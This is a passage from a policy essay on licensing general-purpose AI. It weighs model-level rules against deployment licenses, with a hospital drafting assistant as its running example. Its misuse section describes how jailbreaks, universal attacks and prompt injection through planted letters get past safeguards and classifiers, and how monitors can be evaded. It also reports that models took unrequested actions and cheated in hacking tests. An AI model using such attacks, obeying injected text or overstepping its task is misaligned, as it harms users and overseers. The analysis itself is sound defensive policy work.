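Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, gave Canadian legislators a shorter version of the argument in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. He said nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used in healthcare one day and space exploration the next, so regulating each application would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He said some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and gave the example of general-purpose models that can orient themselves in the world and are highly aware of their context. He wanted rules on applications for other risks, and called the two approaches complementary.

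The whac-a-mole comparison fits a law that bans harmful uses one at a time better than it fits deployment licensing. A licensing regulator would not need a list of every use, because it could forbid high-stakes uses by default and wait for applicants to describe theirs. Harris's point about irreducible risks is harder to answer, since a model that behaves dangerously without anyone directing it to may not stay within the use its operator declared.

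In testimony also reproduced by openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the law should cover general-purpose systems in particular, because they could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms are the least certain. He added that stricter oversight of general systems would encourage developers to make specialized ones. He argued that most users in business, science and medicine want a system that is good at one kind of question, and that a general model can be turned into a much less harmful one that "doesn't know everything about the world".

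This incentive exists only if specialized systems face less oversight. If a hospital needed the same license for a general model as for a narrow one, the license would give developers no reason to specialize. A regulator could require less of applicants whose models contain less knowledge, but it would have to decide what counts as specialized. A general model instructed to discuss only discharge summaries still has its other knowledge in its weights, where a thief could use it. Bengio's argument requires that knowledge to be absent. It also requires developers to value the lighter rules more than the convenience of selling one model to everybody.

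### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much the uncovered routes could matter. Suppose that in any given year, the chance of serious harm is 2% from uses that a license would cover, 1% from stolen weights and 1% from the developer's internal use. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is one minus the chance of avoiding all three:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 3.95%

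Now suppose that deployment licenses cut the chance of harm from licensed use by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%. The total becomes:

1 − (0.998 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 2.19%

The licenses have removed nine-tenths of the largest risk but less than half of the total. The table also shows other cases, including rules on the developer that halve the risks from theft and internal use.

| Rules in force | Licensed use | Theft | Internal use | Total |
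|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3.95% |
| Licenses that work 90% of the time | 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 2.19% |
| Perfect licenses | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| Rules on the developer only | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.98% |
| Licenses and rules on the developer | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.20% |

With these inputs, licenses alone do more than rules on the developer alone. But once the licenses are in place, perfecting them would save only another 0.2 percentage points, while adding the rules on the developer would save about a full point.

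Nobody has measured these chances, and different numbers could reverse the conclusion. If theft and internal use each carried a risk of 0.1%, licenses would cut the total from 2.20% to 0.40%, leaving little for model-level rules to prevent. Model-level rules would also add little if theft and internal use were serious risks but no available rule reduced them much. A regulator might also refuse to license any use of a model unless its developer had secured the weights. The license would then reduce the risk of theft too, but only by putting a duty on the developer.

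The assumption of independence matters less. If the three kinds of harm always occurred in the same years, the total would be 2% without licenses and 1% with them, so half the risk would remain. The severity of the harms could matter a great deal, because the calculation gives the same weight to every serious event, from a run of wrong doses at one hospital to an epidemic started with the help of a stolen model. If theft tends to lead to the worst outcomes, the case for rules on the model is stronger than these totals suggest.

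### The European Union's two layers

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties at both levels. A system is "high-risk" mainly because of its intended purpose, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" because of its capabilities. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can designate other models, considering factors such as their autonomy, the number of tasks they can learn and whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to use this power.

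Developers of these models must evaluate them, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it may be different companies, each with its own duties. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system without waiting for a regulator's permission, so the high-risk layer does not amount to deployment licensing.

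The duties on models also took effect first, on August 2, 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due to follow in 2026, but the Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other European laws already regulate. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives these new dates, which were still a proposal at the time and became law in July 2026.

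Suppose a hospital's personnel office starts using the assistant that drafts discharge summaries to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Employment is a high-risk area under the AI Act, so this change in the system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the hospital then takes on the duties of the system's provider. The original provider no longer has those duties but must cooperate and supply the necessary information. A deployment license would require the hospital to ask permission before making the change, whereas the AI Act makes the hospital responsible for the change and depends on the hospital to recognize that the new use is high-risk.

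That line is hard to see when a system has no particular purpose. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says organizations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, since anyone could use them for a listed purpose. It answers that the user defines the purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, likewise says in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to discern.

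Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the description of the intended purpose as fundamental and address general-purpose systems whose providers have not clearly excluded high-risk uses. Providers would probably be wise to exclude those uses in their terms. This would produce something like a declared use, but the provider would declare it without a regulator's approval.

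A different test applies to people who alter the model itself. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), someone who retrains a model becomes the provider of a new one if the retraining takes about a third of the computing power used for the original. The makers of Dolphin, Howard's example of cheap retraining, would have fallen far short of that threshold, as would someone who removed a model's safeguards with as little computing power.

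Using both layers also adds to the compliance burden. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that the Act's most burdensome parts are those that apply general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific criteria to the same system at once. He expects more interest groups to demand their own tests as systems become more general. Any country that adds deployment licenses to model-level rules risks a similar burden, especially if the developer and the hospital have to prove the same things to different offices.

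### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers can reduce duplicated work by separating "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do before it is deployed in any particular setting, from "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a specific setting. Most traditional safety engineering is downstream. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mostly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

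McDermid and colleagues know from experience how hard it is to certify a part without knowing its use. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might put at every wheel, at each front wheel and on the rear axle, or only at the back. Analyzing every arrangement was more complex than analyzing an actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than the motor has positions, so a complete safety case for the model looks hopeless, which supports licensing particular uses.

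But downstream analysis has a weakness when many deployments share a model. Engineers call it a *common mode failure* when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. If a regulator licensed 200 hospitals one by one to use the same model, each hospital might show in its application that its doctors could cope with an occasional error, but an update that made the model misread one drug's name would affect all 200 at once. Somebody has to examine the shared model, and the developer is best placed to do it.

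McDermid and colleagues also describe a way to adapt safety cases to general-purpose models. An *inability* argument is that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A *control* argument is that existing measures would prevent the outcome. If a developer can show that its model is unable to help with a biological weapon, that finding holds for every licensed use and for a stolen copy, at least until someone retrains the model or gives it better tools. An argument that relies on filters and account checks holds only where those measures are in place. A hospital can therefore use the developer's inability argument, but it needs its own control argument.

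In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) proposed nearly the opposite division. The European Union was then considering requirements for general-purpose models, and he argued that good design by the developer could not guarantee that a model would work safely and fairly in every later product. He wanted developers who sold models for high-risk uses to hand over the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it without limit, remove parts of it or retrain it. This work is difficult through the developer's servers, and the buyer pays for every test. Once the buyer had the model, the government could put all the duties on the buyer.

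This would give the hospital better evidence about its own use. It would also put copies of the weights in many more places, and Engler concedes that his proposal would probably make harms from the spread of models mildly worse. Continuing the calculation with invented numbers, suppose ten hospitals each hold a copy that adds a 0.5% yearly chance of serious harm through theft. The risk from theft rises from 1% to about 5.8%, an increase much larger than the 1.8-point reduction from licensing. The increase would be smaller if the hospitals guarded their copies well or the model lacked very dangerous abilities. For the most capable models, a safer license would require cheap and extensive testing on the developer's own servers.

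### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should put less emphasis on models and uses and more on supervising the companies at the frontier. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They suggest the figure only as an illustration. Ball wrote the article before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

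Much of their case rests on the weakness of computing power as a test for dangerous models. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took less than that to train, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics because its developers had trained it to reason before answering. Models of this kind also improve when they get more time to reason, which does not count as training. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power a developer uses to generate training data with another model, restart a failed run or try a technique that brings no benefit.

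A legislature could instead apply the rules whenever a developer finds a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

They also describe dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, and a foreign government could use it to build a powerful model. Or a company might have one model that acts skillfully on its own but knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. Each might pass its tests, but the two would be dangerous together. A deployment license that named one version of one model would not address the danger of combining them either.

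Drug regulation, which Anderljung and colleagues offered as a parallel, is a poor fit in their view. A manufacturer's actions do not usually make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if its internal procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI company resembles the bank because it keeps changing its models and runs them on its own servers. The regulator could require reports regularly and before any major decision, without having to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

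Some companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They have more trouble with dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. Supervising the largest companies would then be necessary but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their approach deals best with internal use and theft from large companies, and is weakest once capable weights are widely available.

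Supervision of companies would not govern how the hospital uses its drafting assistant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be warranted. They advise caution because of bills such as Texas's HB 1709 of 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare. On a broad reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Supervision of companies is compatible with deployment licenses if the legislature defines the licensed uses more narrowly than HB 1709 defined the uses it covered.

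Supervision need not come directly from a government agency. The American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization, according to Lawfare. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

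### The developers' own proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that such rules would cover, published plans for federal legislation in June 2026. By August, three states had enacted laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), but Congress had not settled on an approach. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. OpenAI's plan gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models before release.

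| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; thresholds left open | Developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Testing | CAISI evaluates a model before public release | Developers test their models; independent evaluators review the risk reports |
| Power to stop a release | None; if CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use |
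| Weights | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | A security program for the whole development environment, with regular test attacks |
| Internal use | Periodic assessments by certified outside organizations | Reports every six months that include substantially riskier internal models |
| State laws | Congress should override those on the same risks | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong |

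Both plans would place duties on the developer but judge the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI wants CAISI to assess the risks of the deployed system. The agency in Anthropic's plan could act if the developer or an independent evaluator found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe. A model with a dangerous ability could therefore pass if its filters were good enough. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, who cannot remove the filters. But someone who stole the weights could remove them, so the plans would have to rely mostly on their security duties to guard against theft.

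In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examines OpenAI's plan (Khan, 2026). She observes that developers could release a model once the evaluation deadline had passed, so the evaluation would be only as useful as CAISI's staff and equipment allowed. OpenAI leaves "severe risk" undefined, and there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. Khan also warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement was working. OpenAI proposes to make the evaluations mandatory only after CAISI has built up its expertise, which would lengthen that gap unless Congress also delayed the override.

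Anthropic's plan goes further, but it presents the power to block releases as a set of options. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk by the developer or evaluator, and not on its own judgment of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would make the choice of evaluator critical. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

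ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The first claim is slightly too broad, because Anthropic's plan would allow penalties for inadequately reduced risks. But it is a fair criticism of OpenAI's plan, under which a developer could publish a bad result, explain its response and release the model anyway.

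Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and noted that the company's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The thresholds in Anthropic's plan would spare small developers, which somewhat weakens the accusation. They would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, although Anthropic suggests adding a capability test later.

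Neither plan includes licenses for particular uses. Both address catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not errors like a wrong dose in a discharge summary. If Congress adopted either plan, the hospital's drafting assistant would remain subject to whatever medical, privacy and liability law already applied to it.

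## Misuse: whether a general model can be held to its declared use

The hospital's license would cover only discharge summaries, but the model would keep all its other abilities. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls such abilities "baked in", because a general model often needs only directions and the technical means to carry out a new task. A license can therefore hold the model to one task only if something stops people from giving it other directions.

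The table lists the available limits, starting with those that have the weakest hold on the model.

| Limit | What it restricts at the hospital | What a regulator could inspect | What remains possible if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | What the hospital and its staff have agreed to do | The contract, and records of breaches and penalties | Anything the system can technically do |
| Checks on customers and users | Who can log in | The account list, compared with the staff list | An intruder has the access of the doctor whose password they hold |
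| Instructions and refusal training | Which requests the model tends to answer | The instructions, and refusal rates on test requests | Text on any subject, unless a filter stops it |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Which requests and drafts get through | Test results, settings and the log of flagged requests | Text on any subject, though the log may still show it |
| Limits on tools, data and permissions | What the system can read or change | Software settings, access rights and network traffic | Whatever the wrongly granted tool or record allows |
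| Changes to the model | What the model knows or can do | Training records, and tests of the weights | Whatever the model still knows, or a user can teach it again |

### Contracts and customer checks

A contract doesn't change the software, so it can deter misuse only by threatening people who have something to lose. The hospital could lose its supplier, and a doctor who used the system to plan a crime could lose the right to practice. A license would strengthen the threat by adding legal penalties. Neither the contract nor the license would deter someone who has stolen a password and expects to stay anonymous.

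Identity checks make that intrusion harder, and developers already use them to give different customers different access to the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its account of how it tested and protected the models it released that July, describes programs that reserve the most sensitive hacking and biology capabilities for trusted defenders while the public uses the rest. These programs are already a rough form of deployment licensing, with the company as the regulator. *Addressing Misuse*, an outline of safeguards against deliberate harm, likewise recommends restricting dangerous models to vetted groups and uses, which leaves an attacker fewer points of access to try.

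Vetting confirms a person's identity but reveals little about their intentions. For example, a ward doctor with a grudge would pass every check the hospital could reasonably run.

### Instructions and refusal training

The hospital's system would send the model fixed instructions with every request to draft summaries and decline everything else. The developer would also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests from anyone. Both measures influence the model's behavior without removing its abilities. Rescorla points out that such training is always imperfect, so nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. The same input may also produce different answers at different times. An inspector who tested the hospital's instructions would therefore get useful evidence of how often the model had followed them, but no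 guarantee that it would follow them in future.

Refusal training does not seem to be improving quickly, at least at OpenAI. When the company tested its models against jailbreaks with the other production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI describes these results as directional rather than definitive.

More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government tests of leading models, compares scores on a standard capability test with results from a public competition to attack AI systems. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to how much effort the company puts into them.

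Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and Rescorla notes that this gives users a reason to try again. If a doctor rewords a refused request about a patient who took an overdose, the log may look much like that of someone searching for a jailbreak.

If the instructions and the refusal training both failed, a person at a hospital terminal could get text on any subject. The harm would depend on what that person could get elsewhere. If a public chat service runs the same model with the same safeguards, an intruder gains very little from breaking into the hospital's version, apart from access to patient records. The hospital's system would add to the danger mainly if its model were more capable than those available to the public or had weaker safeguards. A regulator could check both before granting the license.

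### Filters and their wrongful refusals

A filter, often called a classifier, is separate software that reads requests and answers and stops the ones it classes as harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a filter meant to stop questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They work at Anthropic, so the company was testing its own product.

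The filter has two stages. A detector that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every answer and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which examines the request and answer together. Anthropic ran the filter alongside live traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and had added 23% to the computing needed. The new filter needs about 3.5% as much computing as the version before it.

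The 0.05% includes requests that deserved refusal, so the share of wrongful refusals must be lower. If the hospital drafted 200 summaries a day and the same rate applied, the filter would block one every ten days. But the hospital's rate might be different. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, and hospital records mention poisons and infections every day. The regulator should ask for a measurement on the hospital's own records.

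Anthropic also paid people to look for a single attack that would get past the filter and draw detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one that worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find. The previous generation of the filter had let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. Nobody found an attack on the newer filter that worked on all eight questions.

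A successful attack may also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

These are good results for one narrow group of subjects, but they don't show that the filter is secure. Experts outside the paid program had found universal jailbreaks, which work across most dangerous requests in a field, for an intermediate version of the filter. Finding these took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

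Anthropic's filter on a public chat service must allow almost everything and block only a few forbidden subjects, whereas the hospital's filter could block everything except discharge summaries. It could check that each draft has the right sections, names the right patient and mentions only medicines on the hospital's list. An intruder would then have to disguise a forbidden answer as a plausible summary, which would limit how much the answer could contain. This may be the best technical argument for licensing narrow uses rather than a general assistant, which could not be filtered so strictly. However, Cunningham and colleagues did not test a filter this narrow.

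The capabilities behind the filters are also growing more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that in December 2026 the institute said two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the simulated company had no human defenders, so the result shows what an attacker might gain if the filters failed completely, not what customers can ordinarily do.

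### How much work a jailbreak takes

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model, according to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

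Skilled testers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of tests before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. This finding comes from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article on the website of the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks that involved tools. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

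So the same model resisted a broad search through public techniques and failed against specialists, though the specialists may have faced earlier versions of the safeguards. A regulator that accepted only the first kind of test would know that the model could withstand an attacker with little skill. That may be enough for the hospital, but it is much too little for an agent with access to a power company's network.

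OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had fared no better against specialists. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests, the news site The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A licensing regulator would have to insist on testing the version that customers use.

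In the UK AI Security Institute's older tests, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another system released six months later. Yet the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Protection also varied by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, the speaker said that getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, and the institute says other subjects are often much easier. The hospital's regulator could therefore learn little from a good score on biological weapons about whether the system would help a doctor falsify records.

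A regulator would also need a way to decide which failures justify suspending a license. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released a first framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. A license could name a grade that triggers suspension. For now, the framework covers only safeguards against hacking, and the companies under inspection helped write it.

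If the hospital's system refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an attacker can try a model with weaker safeguards. This weakens the case for spending heavily on safeguards for any single deployment. A stricter filter at the hospital would still protect its patients' records, but it would do little to keep general knowledge from someone who can get it more easily elsewhere.

### Repeated attempts

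Testers usually succeed by persisting. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after an unnamed model refused a request, the institute's team used software to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer.

Suppose each attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. One attempt fails with a chance of 0.999, and *n* attempts all fail with a chance of 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

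1 − 0.999^n

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. The safeguard is therefore adequate against a curious doctor who makes a few attempts, but poor against a program that makes thousands.

Published tests suggest that real success rates vary widely. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors. For each result, the table gives the number of attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of success.

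| Test | What counted as success | Success rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's random attacks | An attack that works on most requests in a field | 1 in 16 | 11 |
| Institute's attempts on 22 models | Any harmful behavior | 1 in 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's random attacks | An attack that works on most requests in a field | 1 in 56 | 39 |
| Anthropic's previous filter | Detailed answers to more than five of eight questions | 1 in 53,000 | 37,000 |
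| Anthropic's newer filter | Detailed answers to more than five of eight questions | 1 in 198,000 | 137,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the testers set different tasks and one of FAR.AI's attacks involved many separate requests. The last figure rests on a single success, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 330.

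Real attempts aren't independent either. People learn from their failures, which raises their success rate, while a program that sends near-copies of one bad idea may never succeed. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can also reuse it. They could search for one on another service that uses the same model and filter, then try it once at the hospital, whose log would show a single odd request. Only the developer, which sees traffic from all its customers, would have a good chance of noticing the search.

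Monitoring changes the arithmetic by ending the sequence early. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of triggering an immediate ban. After every attempt the attacker has succeeded, lost the account or earned another try, so the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

The attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 2%, even if they planned thousands of attempts, because the account lasts for only about 20 attempts. If each failure carried a 1% risk of a ban, the chance of success would be 9%, and with a 50% risk it would be 0.2%.

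But an attacker who can open fifty accounts and make about 20 attempts on each gets 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. The value of bans therefore depends on how hard accounts are to get. On a public service that asks only for an email address, getting fifty may be very easy. At the hospital, the identity checks that looked weak by themselves make bans effective, because each account belongs to a named doctor and an attacker would have to steal fifty passwords.

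In the license sketched earlier, a pharmacist reviews a sample of drafts once a month. That would catch careless prescribing but would be too late to stop an automated attack that finishes overnight, so the automatic flags would have to suspend an account immediately. If 0.05% of drafts set off false alarms, a hospital that made 6,000 drafts a month would get about three, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

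Monitoring can also help after a jailbreak has succeeded. If an attacker needed 100 forbidden answers for a long project and each had a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be about 0.6%. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations, which could also expose someone who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces. Monitoring offers much less protection against an attacker who needs only one answer.

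The 5% detection rate in these examples is invented, and a license would have to be based on a measured rate. Such measurements can be misleading. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of test attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

### Tools, data and permissions

The hospital's system cannot send an email if it has no means of sending one, however many times someone tries to make it. A model acts on the world by producing a structured request for a tool, and ordinary software then decides whether to carry it out. Rescorla observes that ordinary software, unlike models, is largely predictable. An inspector can read the software's settings, try a forbidden action and expect the same result the next day. Rescorla describes the current best practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage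 it can do.

This approach requires narrow tools. A tool that looks up one patient's medicines is narrow, but one that runs commands on a computer lets the model do nearly anything the computer's user could do there. Rescorla warns that the safety of a given tool can be very hard to reason about. A license should therefore specify which records each tool can open and which actions it can take, not just its name.

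Text from outsiders is another risk, because it may contain hidden directions for the model. The hospital's records include letters from other clinics, so an attacker might not need an account. OpenAI tests its models against known attacks of this type. GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 on attacks that arrive through search results and other tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91, which is still too low for a system that can prescribe. The hospital's system, however, can only read records and display text, so a planted letter could at worst corrupt a draft, which a doctor would still have to sign.

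Models may also exceed a declared use even when no one is attacking them. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't requested, though it rarely did so. In the institute's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. During one impossible task it ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Written instructions would be a weak barrier for an agent like this, so the operator should block unneeded network connections.

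The institute also found that monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning. A license for an agent should probably require the operator to keep records of both the actions and the reasoning. The discharge system takes so few actions that records of its drafts and searches may be enough.

Limits on tools and data are the strongest part of the hospital's license because most of the harm the system could do there would require taking an action or using a patient's record. These limits do not stop the system from sharing dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for a poison, which it can display without tools.

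### Changing what the model can do

One way to keep knowledge from users is to keep it out of the model. The hospital could do this most thoroughly by replacing the general model with a small specialist. A developer could have the large model write many thousands of summaries of invented patient records, have doctors correct a sample, and train a much smaller model on the results. The specialist might never learn to code or discuss weapons, but it would probably handle unusual cases less well, and the hospital would need a new specialist for its next task.

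Another method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. This is cheaper than training a new model, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the existing techniques are vulnerable to attack and often damage other abilities. Someone with the weights can typically undo the unlearning with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer.

In 2025, *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a third method, which was to remove dangerous material before training. The researchers used a list of key terms to find documents that might concern biological threats, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to discard. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.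 The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Models with safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as many steps. Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

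This is the best evidence that a developer can build a lasting limit into the weights, but the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and did not test the ability to make a weapon. Their models were small and not meant to match the leading ones. Each retraining attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and a serious attacker could do far more. The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* still says it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

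Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when given a relevant passage. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied passages together. A filtered model may therefore be much less limited when it has a search tool. The hospital's system has no web access, which would help preserve the effect of the filtering.

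The researchers point out that a developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. It could train a model without the dangerous material, store that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A virology laboratory's license could then include the database while the hospital's left it out, even though both used the same weights. A leak of the weights would not by itself expose the database.

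It is unclear how much ordinary medical knowledge the hospital's model would also lose through filtering. To check that the filtered models still knew harmless biology, the researchers used high-school and college questions, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap heavily with the dangerous material. A doctor treating a patient with an infectious disease might therefore find the model less useful.

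### A licensed model or a bounded one

Deployment licenses were meant to spare developers the work of meeting the bounded-operation requirement, but a developer that narrows its model has done part of that work anyway. If the narrowed model is licensed for use in a hospital, whether it still counts as a general model depends on what a copy could do without the hospital's accounts, filters and tools.

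A small specialist model could do very little. A stolen copy might write discharge summaries convincing enough to help someone commit insurance fraud, but no one would fear a catastrophe. Because its weights limit it to its domain, a regulator could answer most questions about its effects outside the hospital before anyone applied for a license. It would be close to a bounded model in Mateusz's sense. The hospital might still need permission to use it, because a wrong dose is as harmful from a small model as from a large one, but the license would not have to prevent misuse of unrelated abilities.

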